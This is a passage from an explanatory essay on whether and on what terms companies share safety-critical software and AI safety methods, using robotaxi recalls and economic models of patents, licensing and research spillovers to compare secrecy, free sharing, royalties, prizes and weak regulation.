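# Sharing Safety-Critical Software and AI Safety Methods: How Mandates, Free Access and Licensing Affect Innovation

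## What can be shared, and on what terms

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Examples include the programs that steer driverless cars and control pacemakers. When a company finds a way to make such software or an AI model safer, other companies could use the discovery too. The company can keep it secret, sell permission to use it or give it away, or a government can order the company to share it. Which of these happens affects how many people the discovery protects and what a company stands to gain from looking for the next one.

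Cruise, a driverless-car company controlled by General Motors, made such a discovery in the autumn of 2023. On 2 October, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which steered right and braked hard but still hit them. The software mistook the impact for a sideways collision and made the car pull over, dragging the person forward. A month later, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and announced an update that would have kept the car stationary after the collision (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023).

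Suppose that rivals' cars had the same fault, which nobody has established, and that the next such collision would kill someone. Cruise could publish the update, offer it for a fee, or say nothing, so that only its own cars would stop. Related faults have turned up at more than one company. In July 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration or NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency named no company, so the letter does not prove that every developer's cars do this. But that same month Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, reported a recall at one developer. In November Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The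 Same Day*, reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. NHTSA asked the developers to present their solutions to the agency, but not to one another.

### Safety-critical software and safety methods

Engineers define safety-critical software broadly. NASA applies the term to any software that does at least one of five things: causes or contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates a hazard, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage after a hazard has occurred, or detects and corrects a potentially hazardous state. A robotaxi's driving program qualifies because it can cause a crash, and Cruise's collision detector qualifies because it helps limit the damage after one.

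Under NASA's test, nearly the whole driving program is safety-critical, so a duty to share safety-critical software would cover most of what the company has to sell. The term "safety method" is narrower. It means a technique, program, dataset or test that reduces the chance of an accident or misuse, or the harm that results. In a car it might be the updated collision detector, or a set of simulated crashes for checking it. For an AI model it might be a training procedure that teaches the model to refuse to help build a weapon, a second program that screens the model's answers before a user sees them, or a test that measures how often the model deceives people. Even safety methods are hard to separate from the rest of the product, because an improvement such as a better pedestrian detector both prevents accidents and makes a better car.

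### Four things that can change hands

"Share the fix" could mean handing over an idea, a piece of code or a trained model, data and tests, or a report of what went wrong. People who argue about sharing often mean different things by it.

Cruise's update is based on the idea that a car should not pull over after an impact if someone may be under it. A competitor can learn this from one sentence, but it still has to write software that follows the rule using its own cameras and sensors, then check that the change doesn't leave its cars stopped in traffic after every minor collision.

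Code helps a rival more, though how much more depends on how closely the rival's system resembles the original. An AI developer can also release some parts of a system without the rest. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that a training program adjusts as it works through a dataset, and the weights, training code and dataset can each be shared separately. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI at first released a much smaller version with the code for generating text from it, and withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. Outsiders could run the small model but could not retrain it or trace its behaviour back to the data. Contractor and colleagues also point out that engineers can debug and test ordinary software systematically, whereas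 an AI system's output depends on its dataset and training procedure in ways that make it hard to be sure how it will respond to something new. A safety technique that works on one company's model may therefore work less well on another's, so the recipient will also want tests.

A company needs data and tests to tell whether a fix works, as Waymo's experience with school buses suggests. Waymo issued a software recall in 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped buses, and Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that the regulator had begun to question whether the remedy was effective. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents the regulator had learned of happened after the date Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. The inquiry was still open in November 2026.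 If the company that wrote a fix can be in doubt about it for a year, a rival that received only the code would be even less able to tell whether it works.

Some advocates would therefore share the tests but not the driving code. The World Economic Forum's *This is the next step on the road* (2019) argues that companies should pool driving scenarios, such as a particular stretch of highway at a given speed in heavy rain, because these have little to do with any company's core technology. Mobility Engineering's *Open Safety is the Shortcut to Safer ADAS/AD* similarly proposes sharing validation material, and adds that otherwise every company rediscovers the same rare situations by itself.

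Finally, an incident report is a warning. Cruise's rivals could learn from the recall documents what type of collision had occurred, what mistake the software had made and what behaviour the company now wanted, but not how the new detector distinguishes one kind of impact from another. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), on the regulator's form, gives "NR", for "not reported", under "Description of the Cause" and describes the remedy as "an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem".

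The warning is still worth having because the event is so rare. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a rival's cars had the same fault and had driven five million miles, it would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions at that rate. It would probably have seen none, and so would have had no reason to look for the fault.

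### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent comes closest to protecting an idea. It lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years, and in return the inventor must publish how the invention works. AI methods do not always qualify. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports that the US appeals court for patent cases ruled in April 2025 that a claim which merely applies established machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent, and that the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. Improvements to AI itself are more likely to be eligible. USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) announced that the patent office would treat *Ex parte Desjardins*, a ruling in favour of such a claim's eligibility,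 as precedent. So a company with a new way of training models to be safe has a better chance of getting a patent than a company that has run a familiar method over its crash data.

A patent on a training method may be of little use to its owner, who must publish the method but may be unable to tell who is using it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks how an owner would detect infringement when training happens in private.

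Copyright protects a program's code but not its function, so a rival may not copy the collision detector's source code but may write a new program that does the same job. Copyright also covers the wording of an incident report, but not the facts in it. Companies protect much of the rest as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects only as long as the owner keeps it confidential. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) lists trade secrecy as the suitable protection for an AI system's weights, datasets and prompts. According to Fenwick's *Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures*, driverless-car companies may seek the same protection for their algorithms, data pipelines and tools, even though they must disclose safety information to regulators and the public.

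Secrecy suits software and AI training far better than mechanical devices. Anyone who buys a car can unbolt the seat belt and see how it works. US trade-secret law permits this, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, because taking apart a product on public sale is a proper way to learn from it. Cruise never offered its cars for sale, so a rival could not have bought one to dismantle, and dismantling one would not have revealed the driving records or the simulations. An AI company that sells access over the internet gives customers the model's answers but not the model itself. Competitors can try distillation, training their own model on those answers. Beck Reed Riden describes the dispute over whether this counts as ordinary reverse engineering or as taking a secret.

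If a government orders a company to license a patent, other companies get permission to use what the patent describes, but they don't get the settings, failed attempts, test results or engineers' judgement that the patent never contained. Lawyers call this know-how, and some of it is so hard to write down that engineers can pass it on only by working together. A chemist can often make a simple drug from its patent, but a vaccine or other biological product is harder to make that way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna pledged not to enforce its vaccine patents but refused to license its trade secrets to the World Health Organization's mRNA vaccine hub in South Africa, which delayed the hub's work. An AI training method seems closer to a vaccine than to a simple drug in this respect.

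### The range of terms

A licence is a contract in which an owner lets someone else use its property. According to Contractor and colleagues, it must at least state who grants it, who receives it, what it covers, and the restrictions, which may concern place, time, type of use or royalties. Several arrangements lie between keeping a method secret and having to give it away, and they differ in other terms as well as price.

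| Terms | Who decides | Who pays | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The owner | The owner bears the whole cost of research | Only what it can work out for itself |
| Voluntary licence | Owner and user together | The user, at a price both accept | Whatever the contract lists, which can include code, data and training |
| Compulsory licence | A legislature, regulator or court | The user, at a royalty that a law, regulator, court or arbitrator sets, possibly zero | Permission to use the method; know-how only if the order covers it |
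| Free release | The owner | The owner | Whatever the owner publishes, often with conditions |
| Mandatory free sharing | A legislature or regulator | The owner, unless the state reimburses it | Whatever the law requires the owner to hand over |

Voluntary licences include the cross-licence, in which firms let each other use their patents, often with little payment. A compulsory licence with a royalty of zero is mandatory free sharing of whatever it covers.

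Free release means the owner chooses to let anyone use a method without payment. Volvo did this when it opened the patent on its three-point seat belt, and programmers do it when they publish open-source code. Free release can still come with restrictions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes the licences for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Some limit commercial use or the volume of use, and some forbid the user to train a competing model. That last condition suits a safety method poorly if competitors are the ones who need it.

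A scheme can also compel sharing, as some existing statutes do, and still pay the company that collected the data. Chicago Policy Review's *A Data-Sharing Framework To Ensure Self-Driving Cars Are Road-Ready* (2019) outlines two such schemes, which Krompier devised for driverless-car safety data. Under the first, NHTSA would set a minimum volume and range of safety data that each carmaker must use in its designs, and a carmaker that fell short would have to pay for access to another's. Under the second, all carmakers would put their safety data into a common pool and pay a fee to use it. Each would earn royalties based on how much data it contributed and how much the others used that data.

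### Use now against invention later

Sharing an existing fix has clear benefits. Each additional company that adopts it prevents more accidents, and copying a fix usually costs much less than inventing one. Other engineers can also improve it or find uses that its inventor missed, which economists call follow-on innovation. The difficulty is paying for the search for fixes that nobody has found yet.

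Suppose three companies run fleets of the same size, and a safety fix that costs $10 million to develop would save each of them $6 million in accident costs. The fix is worth developing because the total saving would be $18 million. But a company that develops it and must then share it for free saves only its own $6 million, so it loses $4 million overall. The $12 million its rivals gain is a spillover, a benefit from one firm's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. The developer's third of the total saving is a measure of appropriability, the share of an invention's value that its inventor can capture. Each company would do better to free ride, which means using what others paid to create while contributing less or nothing, but if all three wait for another to go first, the fix is never developed.

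Whether the project pays depends on the terms of sharing. If the developer can charge each rival $3 million, its total return is $12 million and the project pays, while both rivals are still better off than without the fix. A developer that keeps the fix secret collects no fees, but it may attract passengers who prefer the safer car. A company may also have its own reasons to give a fix away, because when one driverless car injures somebody, passengers may lose faith in all of them and regulators may tighten the rules for everyone. The loss a firm suffers this way from a rival's accident is the shared accident cost. If giving the fix to each rival saves the developer $2.5 million of that cost, free release returns $11 million on an outlay of $10 million, without a law or a licence fee. Formal models, including *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), replace these made-up figures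 with equations for what each firm would choose.

The $6 million in the example counts only the company's own losses, but much of the harm from an accident falls on others, such as the pedestrian. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies this point to AI, saying that companies have too little reason to invest in preventing harms that fall on third parties and are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Spending on safety can therefore be too low even when every firm keeps all its secrets, and a sharing rule that reduced that spending would make the shortfall worse.

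Much also depends on which of the four things the rule covers. The World Economic Forum argued that sharing driving scenarios should cause little controversy, since they reveal hardly anything about a company's technology and just take time and effort to collect. However, a free rider that uses other companies' scenarios saves that time and effort.

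## Economic models of the incentive to invest

Much of the economics of invention starts from the fact that information costs far more to find than to copy. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated inventions as information and concluded that competing firms would produce too little of it.

### Why inventors capture too little

Risk is one reason companies may invest too little in research. A company can hardly insure a research project against failure the way it insures a building against fire, because a researcher who can collect on a failure has less reason to succeed. A large firm can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this was only a partial remedy.

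Collecting payment is harder still. Arrow imagined tests which reveal that a certain metal resists heat. Anyone who uses the metal for that property is using the discovery, and so is anyone it prompts to test related metals. To be rewarded in full, the discoverer would have to be paid by all these people and by anyone who benefits from the later discoveries. Patent law covers much less, so that courts can enforce it. Arrow expected the shortfall in reward to be worst for basic research, which is used mainly as an input to other people's research.

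Information is also hard to sell because, as Arrow put it, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has it for free. A company that wants $3 million for a licence to its collision detector has to explain to a rival what the detector does, after which the rival may not need the licence. A patent avoids this problem because the rival can read the method but still needs permission to use it. The owner of a trade secret has to get the rival to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

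Even if an inventor could charge everyone who uses a discovery, the discovery would be underused. Once it exists, one more user costs almost nothing, so the best price is zero, but a price of zero pays for no research. Any higher price keeps some users out, so the more successfully an owner turns an invention into property, the less people use it.

Arrow also calculated what an invention is worth to an inventor who can charge royalties. Suppose the invention cuts the unit cost of a product from c to c′. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is c. If the saving is modest, the inventor can charge producers a royalty of up to c − c′ per unit, because they would go back to the old method if it were higher. A monopolist that makes the same invention gains only the increase in its own profit.

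Suppose customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, and an invention cuts the cost per unit from $60 to $50. The competitive industry sells 40 units, so an inventor who licenses the invention to it collects $400. A monopolist's profit rises by $225, from $400 to $625. If the product sold at its new cost of $50, the total benefit would be $450. The inventor's incentive is therefore almost twice the monopolist's, but still less than the potential benefit. It falls further short for larger inventions, because the price falls and customers keep part of the benefit.

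Arrow's comparison favours licensing a safety method widely over using it only in one dominant company's products. But in making it, Arrow assumed that nobody could copy an invention without paying and that producers received the whole saving. If pedestrians also benefit, a royalty based only on what producers save will be too low.

### Spillovers and joint research

Arrow treated copying mainly as a loss to the inventor. Michael Spence, in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984), pointed out that it also saves the industry money. In Spence's model, each of n firms does some research and receives a fraction β of what each other firm finds. If each firm does m units of research, each can use m(1 + β(n − 1)) units. The industry must therefore do nz/(1 + β(n − 1)) units in total to bring every firm up to a given level of knowledge z.

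If five firms each need 10 units of research to reach a target, they must do 50 units in total when there are no spillovers (β = 0), but only 10 between them when spillovers are complete (β = 1). Spillovers therefore reduce the amount of research the industry needs, but they also weaken each firm's incentive to do it. Spence preferred to restore that incentive with subsidies and let the knowledge spread.

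D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, asked whether the firms could restore the incentive themselves. Their model has two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. A firm that does x units of research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, and the research costs gx²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Write M for the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial unit cost, and b for how fast the price falls as output rises. If each firm sets its research budget alone, it does

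x = (2 − β)M / [4.5bg − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

and if the two set their budgets together to maximise their combined profit, while still competing for customers, each does

x = (1 + β)M / [4.5bg − (1 + β)²].

Firms do the same amount of research whether they decide together or separately when β = 0.5. When β is lower, one firm's research reduces the other's sales, so firms that decide together take that loss into account and do less research. When β is higher, one firm's research raises the other's sales, and firms that decide together do more. The table uses the formulas with M = 100, b = 1 and g = 3.

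| Spillover β | Research per firm, budgets set alone | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Research per firm, budgets set together | Fall in each firm's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 17.4 | 21.1 | 42.1 |

If a government makes firms share all their results but they still set their research budgets separately, each firm halves its research, from 17.4 to 8.7. Its production costs fall by as much as before because it can also use its rival's results. Research spending falls by three quarters, which is the saving Spence described. Of the arrangements in the table, firms do the most research when they share results and set budgets together, and the least when they set budgets together but keep their results to themselves.

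The model therefore supports joint safety laboratories more strongly than it supports a duty to publish alone. It does not support letting companies coordinate prices as well. With large spillovers, two firms that merged their research and sales would do even more research, since they would keep more of the benefit, but for most parameter values they would produce less than if they cooperated only on research. An erratum by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected the 1988 paper's ranking for small spillovers. When β is 0.4 or less, firms that compete in both research and sales come closest to the socially best amount of research.

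A legislator cannot simply set the spillover parameter β to 1. According to the erratum, spillovers depend on the kind of research, the kind of product and the contract between the firms, and integrated laboratories are one example of how to reach complete sharing. Generic research spreads more easily than work on a specific application. In the model of *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, firms do joint and separate research at the same time, and what they learn together makes their separate research more productive. Joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are larger.

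D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis "very partial". It assumes two identical firms, linear demand and research with predictable results, and the only harm it includes comes through the price. The threshold of 0.5 depends on those assumptions, so comparing it with measured spillovers among car companies would be a mistake.

### Long patents with capped royalties

Another way to spread a method while still rewarding its inventor is to let everyone use it for a limited fee. Pankaj Tandon's *Optimal Patents with Compulsory Licensing* (1982) models a patent owner who must license anyone who asks, at a royalty capped by the government. In this model, the best combination of royalty cap and patent length is a low cap and a patent that never expires.

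*Optimal Patent Policy with Negative Externalities*, by the economist Hours, gives a version simple enough to check by hand. Let w be the permitted royalty as a share of what an unregulated owner would charge. With straight-line demand, the owner's income is proportional to w(2 − w). The deadweight loss, which is the benefit lost because the royalty keeps some buyers away, is proportional to w². Halving the royalty from its unregulated level costs the owner a quarter of its income but removes three quarters of the deadweight loss.

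The owner can make up the lost quarter by collecting royalties for longer. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a perpetual patent at about 39% of the full royalty is worth as much to its owner as a 20-year patent at the full royalty, but it causes roughly a quarter as much deadweight loss.

Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, generalised the argument. They measured a patent's breadth by the yearly profit π that it lets the owner make. If the patent lasts T years, the discount rate is i and profits stop when it expires, it is worth

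V = π(1 − e^(−iT)) / i.

A government that wants to give an inventor $10 million in present value can allow a profit of about $1.27 million a year for ten years or $500,000 a year forever. Gilbert and Shapiro's key condition is that each extra dollar of yearly profit harms buyers more than the last. Extending the patent increases the reward and the harm in the same proportion. When the condition holds, the government should spread the reward over the longest possible patent, which keeps the yearly profit as low as possible.

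A perpetual royalty is worth little on a software safety method that will be obsolete in five years. Capping the royalty at 39% of the full rate would cost the method's owner 37% of its income, and there would be no later royalties to make up the loss. The theory therefore suits long-lived inventions such as the seat belt better than software patches.

Other economists have found conditions under which short, broad patents do better. In *Patent Length and the Timing of Innovative Activity*, Gans and King (2007) modeled inventors who choose when to invent, and found that breadth is better than length at getting them to invent at the right time. Timing matters for a fix that somebody needs this year. According to *Patent Races and Optimal Patent Breadth and Length* (Denicolò, 1996), the case for short, broad patents also grows stronger the less efficiently firms compete in the product market.

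Hours changes a different assumption and supposes that the invention harms third parties. A high royalty then does some good by reducing use. Antibiotics are the standard example. Every course of treatment gives resistant bacteria a chance to spread, so a patent that raises the price may keep the drug effective for longer. By contrast, each extra user of a safety method protects people who are not its customers. That strengthens the case for a low royalty, provided that the inventor is rewarded some other way. Hours also finds that, when the potential harm is large enough, giving stronger patents to firms whose research strategy made their inventions less harmful works better than a uniform patent.

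A cap applies the same price to every kind of use. *Progress in the Useful Arts* (Cooter and Hacohen, 2020) instead argues that protection should be strong against people who use an invention to make or consume things and weak against people who use it to invent. Under this rule, a carmaker that installed a rival's collision detector would pay, while an engineer who took the detector apart to build a better one would owe little or nothing.

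### A worked example

These models treat an invention as a way to cut production costs. A company that makes its product safer also considers its reputation and its rivals' customers. A small example with made-up numbers can include both.

Suppose a company does x units of safety research at a total cost of x²/2, so that the next unit always costs about x. Each unit saves it a in accident costs. If the company keeps the method to itself, each unit also wins it e from its rival's customers. If the rival uses the method, the company gives up e, but it saves s in shared accident cost and collects a royalty r. A company that wants the most profit keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

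- under secrecy, x = a + e
- under free sharing, x = a + s
- under a licence, x = a + s + r

Sharing therefore raises research only if s + r is greater than e.

The value of the research to society differs from its value to either company. Suppose each unit of research is worth 10 to society for every company that uses it. The gain e is a transfer, because one company wins the customers that the other loses. The royalty is also a transfer, so neither adds to the total. After subtracting the research cost of x²/2, the net value to society is 10x − x²/2 under secrecy and 20x − x²/2 when both companies use the research.

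In one example, a collision fix has a = 4, e = 3 and s = 1. Accidents are expensive for the company, and passengers blame the whole industry when a rival's car has one. In another, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice has a = 1, e = 8 and s = 0. The chatbot's company bears little of the harm itself, but customers such as schools will switch to whichever chatbot is safest.

| Terms | Collision fix: research | Collision fix: net value | Chatbot filter: research | Chatbot filter: net value |
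|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 7 | 45.5 | 9 | 49.5 |
| Free sharing | 5 | 87.5 | 1 | 19.5 |
| Royalty of 1 | 6 | 102 | 2 | 38 |
| Royalty of 3 | 8 | 128 | 4 | 72 |
| Royalty of 9 | rival refuses | – | 10 | 150 |

For the collision fix, free sharing reduces research from 7 units to 5 but almost doubles the net value, because two fleets use the result. The fall in research spending therefore doesn't show that the policy failed. For the chatbot filter, free sharing cuts research from nine units to one, and the one shared unit is worth less than nine secret units. The 1956 court decree that made the Bell System license its patents for free gave economists a rare chance to see whether the loss of research or the gain from wider use was larger for real inventions.

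A royalty improves on free sharing for both methods, but the right level differs. To keep research as high as under secrecy, the royalty must be at least e − s, which is 2 for the collision fix and 8 for the filter. A regulator who cared about net value could set it lower. For the filter, a royalty of about 1.65 gives the same net value as secrecy, although research falls from 9 units to under 3. At a lower royalty, such as the cap of 1, the public would be better off if the company kept the filter secret.

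There is also a limit to the royalty a developer can charge. Suppose the rival would save the same a by using the method, and would stop losing e. It will then pay up to a + e, which is 7 for the collision fix and 9 for the filter. It would therefore refuse to pay a royalty of 9 for the collision fix.

A regulator should therefore base the royalty on what the developer loses when its rival becomes equally safe, rather than on what the research cost. However, the developer knows e much better than the regulator does and has an incentive to exaggerate it. A single rate for all methods would avoid disputes over e, but a rate of 1 would work well for the collision fix and badly for the filter.

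A cap can also fail if it applies only to patents. The filter's developer makes a profit of 40.5 under secrecy and 2 under the capped licence, so it would not file a patent. Gallini (2002) describes the conventional view that patents give inventors a reason to disclose as well as to do research. If the state makes patents much less valuable, it may also lose the disclosure, unless it can compel companies to reveal their secrets.

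### What changes when the assumptions do

Suppose first that the rival also does research, with the same costs and benefits, and that the two companies' discoveries add up. Under secrecy, each tries to take the other's customers, but neither succeeds because they do equal amounts of research. For the collision fix, each does 7 units and earns a profit of 3.5. If both have to share, each does 5 units, can use all 10, and earns 32.5. Net value to society rises from 91 to 175. Both companies would sign a cross-licence, though each would also like to use the other's results while withholding its own.

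The chatbot companies would also like a free cross-licence, which should worry the public. Under secrecy, each company does 9 units of research and loses 31.5, because competing for customers costs more than it brings in. With sharing, each makes a profit of 1.5, but net value falls from 99 to 39 because that competition had made the chatbots safer. Close competitors who agree to share everything for free may in effect be agreeing to stop competing on safety.

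If the two companies' discoveries overlap, secrecy wastes money. If each spends 24.5 to find the same 7 units, together they spend twice what they would if one did the research and shared it. But if they must share, each can free ride on the other's research. Models built for AI companies cover this problem in more detail.

The example also assumes that a method works as well for the rival as for its inventor, but often the rival will need to adapt it first. If only half the value transfers, the developer keeps half the customers it would have won under secrecy and saves half the shared accident cost. For the collision fix, free sharing then gives 6 units of research and a net value of 72, which is less than with perfect transfer but still better than secrecy. For the filter, the developer does 5 units of research rather than 1, and net value is 62.5, higher than under secrecy or perfect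 free sharing, because the difficulty of copying protects the developer in much the way a royalty would. For a product like the filter, a rule that required companies to publish a method but not to help rivals install it could therefore do better than one that required full assistance, although full assistance is better for the collision fix.

The two companies must also agree on a price for the licence. The developer wants at least e − s per unit and the rival will pay at most a + e, so their joint gain from a deal is only a + s per unit. That is 5 for the collision fix and 1 for the filter. If the developer has already found 9 units of the filter, a licence would gain the companies 9 and society 90, so legal fees of 10 would be enough to prevent the deal. Voluntary licensing is therefore most likely to fail where safety is mainly a selling point, and a compulsory licence or a standard contract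 can do the most good there, as long as the royalty is high enough.

Liability raises a. If courts made each chatbot company pay the full 10 for every unit of harm it could have prevented, free sharing would produce 10 units of research and a net value of 150, the same as the royalty of 9. The companies' joint gain from a licence would rise from 1 per unit to 10, so fewer deals would fail. Liability alone would not persuade a company to share, though. A company that kept the filter secret would do 18 units of research, spending up to 18 on a unit worth 10 to society, because it would still be trying to win its rival's customers as well as avoid damages.

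### Paying for research without restricting its use

A royalty rewards the developer, but as a price, it also determines who uses the method. Arrow saw that these two functions could be separated if someone other than the users paid. The state could then reward the inventor and let everyone use the invention for free.

In the worked example, a prize could achieve more than any royalty. With two users, the best amount of research is 20 units, where the last unit costs as much as it is worth. A developer that had to share would do that much research if the state paid it 15 per unit for the collision fix or 19 for the filter, which is more than any rival would pay in royalties. Net value would be 200, before counting the cost of raising the taxes for the prize.

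To set such a prize, however, the state has to know what the method is worth, which for a safety method means estimating how many accidents it prevents. Collisions like the Cruise one are so rare that a prize committee relying on road data might wait years for enough evidence. If the committee paid for good results in simulated crashes instead, companies would have a reason to improve their simulator scores whether or not the cars became safer.

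With a subsidy, the state pays a share of the research cost, so it doesn't need to value the result. To get 10 units of research under free sharing, the state would have to cover half the cost of the collision fix and 90% of the cost of the filter. At 90%, the company has little reason to control spending, and it can describe almost any engineering on a chatbot as safety work. Arrow made a similar point about military cost-plus contracts, under which the government repaid a firm's costs and added a fee. These contracts shifted the risk to the government, which was best able to bear it, but weakened the firm's incentive to be efficient. Arrow thought they were less bad than they looked, since a firm that wasted money might not get the next contract.

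Deciding the total budget is no easier. Arrow's best suggestion was to look at the returns on past research and spend more if they had been high. That requires a record of those returns, which economists had begun to compile for hybrid corn.

The state can also buy a finished method and release it. The filter's owner would want at least 72 for its 9 units, because it would lose customers worth that much, and society would gain 90 from letting the rival use them. If developers could count on being paid 72, they would do as much research as under secrecy, and net value would be 139.5. But only the owner knows the lowest price it would accept, so an official might offer 60 and be refused, or offer 100 and overpay.

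Governments have tried buying earlier in the process too. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. It announced roughly what it wanted, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Air Corps flew them against each other. The winner got a production contract, and the losers lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile could cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force chose from drawings and paid the development costs. Companies then promised too much, and the Air Force tended to pick the most optimistic proposal. Hitch thought that sharing the risk between the government and the company might be part of the answer, but he did not know how to write the contract.

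## Models of safety investment among AI companies

The economic models discussed so far involve two competing firms that sell similar products. AI companies differ from these firms in three ways that matter for sharing safety methods. First, many other firms may build one developer's model into their products and then depend on that developer's safety work. Second, a bad enough failure at one AI company could ruin all of them. Third, if a company announces that it has found a danger in its own model, competitors may conclude that the model is more advanced than they thought.

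Spillovers and large upfront costs probably still lead laboratories to do too little exploratory safety research, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues. Several economists and computer scientists have modeled how the AI industry's structure affects that shortfall.

### One provider and its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models one company that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the model provider's. Both can make such mistakes less common by collecting safety data, which are examples for training the model to avoid them.

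Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider chooses its data knowing how the fees and the firms' own spending will respond. A firm's cost per unit of output is

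cost = F + L/N^t, where N = k + n^ρ.

F is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including accidents that no amount of data would prevent. L is the avoidable accident cost when N is 1, and t measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. N combines the firm's own data, k, with the provider's, n, which counts the model's initial safety as one unit. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suit a particular firm's work less well. If t = 1, doubling N halves the avoidable accident cost. If ρ = 0.5, 16 units of the provider's data help a firm as much as 4 units of its own, but they help every firm at once.

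Each firm has a target for N, the point at which another unit of data would cost more than it saved, and collects whatever the provider has not supplied. Suppose eight firms each have a target of 10, data costs everyone 1 per unit, and the provider charges a flat subscription that captures half of what each firm gains from the model. The provider then does best to supply only 4 units. These count as 2 toward each firm's target, so each firm collects the other 8 itself.

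If the provider collected 16 units instead, they would be worth 4 to each firm, and each firm would need to add only 6. The extra 12 units would cost 12 and save the eight firms a total of 16, so the industry would gain 4. But the provider would recover only half of the 16 through higher fees, so it would lose 4. The provider underinvests because it pays the whole cost of data that help everyone but gets only part of the benefit through bargaining.

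The customers' products are equally safe either way in this example, because these firms collect the data the provider doesn't supply, but the industry spends more than it needs to. Safety suffers only if the provider supplies so much data that the firms have stopped collecting their own, since any shortfall in the provider's data then makes the products less safe for the public.

The firms also set a higher target than they would if they could agree on one, because part of what an agency gains from a safer chatbot is business that the others lose. Under Tsoy's formulas, if eight firms with moderately close substitutes each choose a target of 10, the target that maximises their joint profit is about 5.5. Agencies that coordinated their safety budgets to maximise profit would cut them nearly in half, and the avoidable accident cost would almost double.

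The public would have no reason to welcome that cut. Adding customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products to the industry's profit raises the best target to about 9.9, almost exactly the 10 that competition produces. That figure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so even 10 may be too low.

Tsoy also considers what happens when firms can use a free open-weight model instead. Its availability lowers the fees the provider can charge but does not change how much safety data anyone collects. Firms that switch to the open model lose the provider's further safety work, and their products may become less safe. Someone still has to pay for safety work on a free model after its release.

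Tsoy's model applies to frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer in a predictable way as data accumulate, and it excludes catastrophic risks. The provider in the model sells to customers but never licenses its safety data to competing providers, so the model covers how safety work spreads down a supply chain but not between rivals.

### Why a weak safety rule can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for the safety of the customers' products never reduces the amount of safety data, although a very strict one may deter firms from using AI. In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), by contrast, a weak minimum can make the product less safe if it applies only to the "specialist" that adapts an AI model and not to the "generalist" that builds it.

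In the simplest case, the product earns revenue equal to its safety level, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. If two companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The generalist can stop doing safety work, leaving the specialist to supply all 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.240 and earns it 0.245, just enough to keep it in business. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, and for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some legal minimum below the unregulated safety level has this effect.

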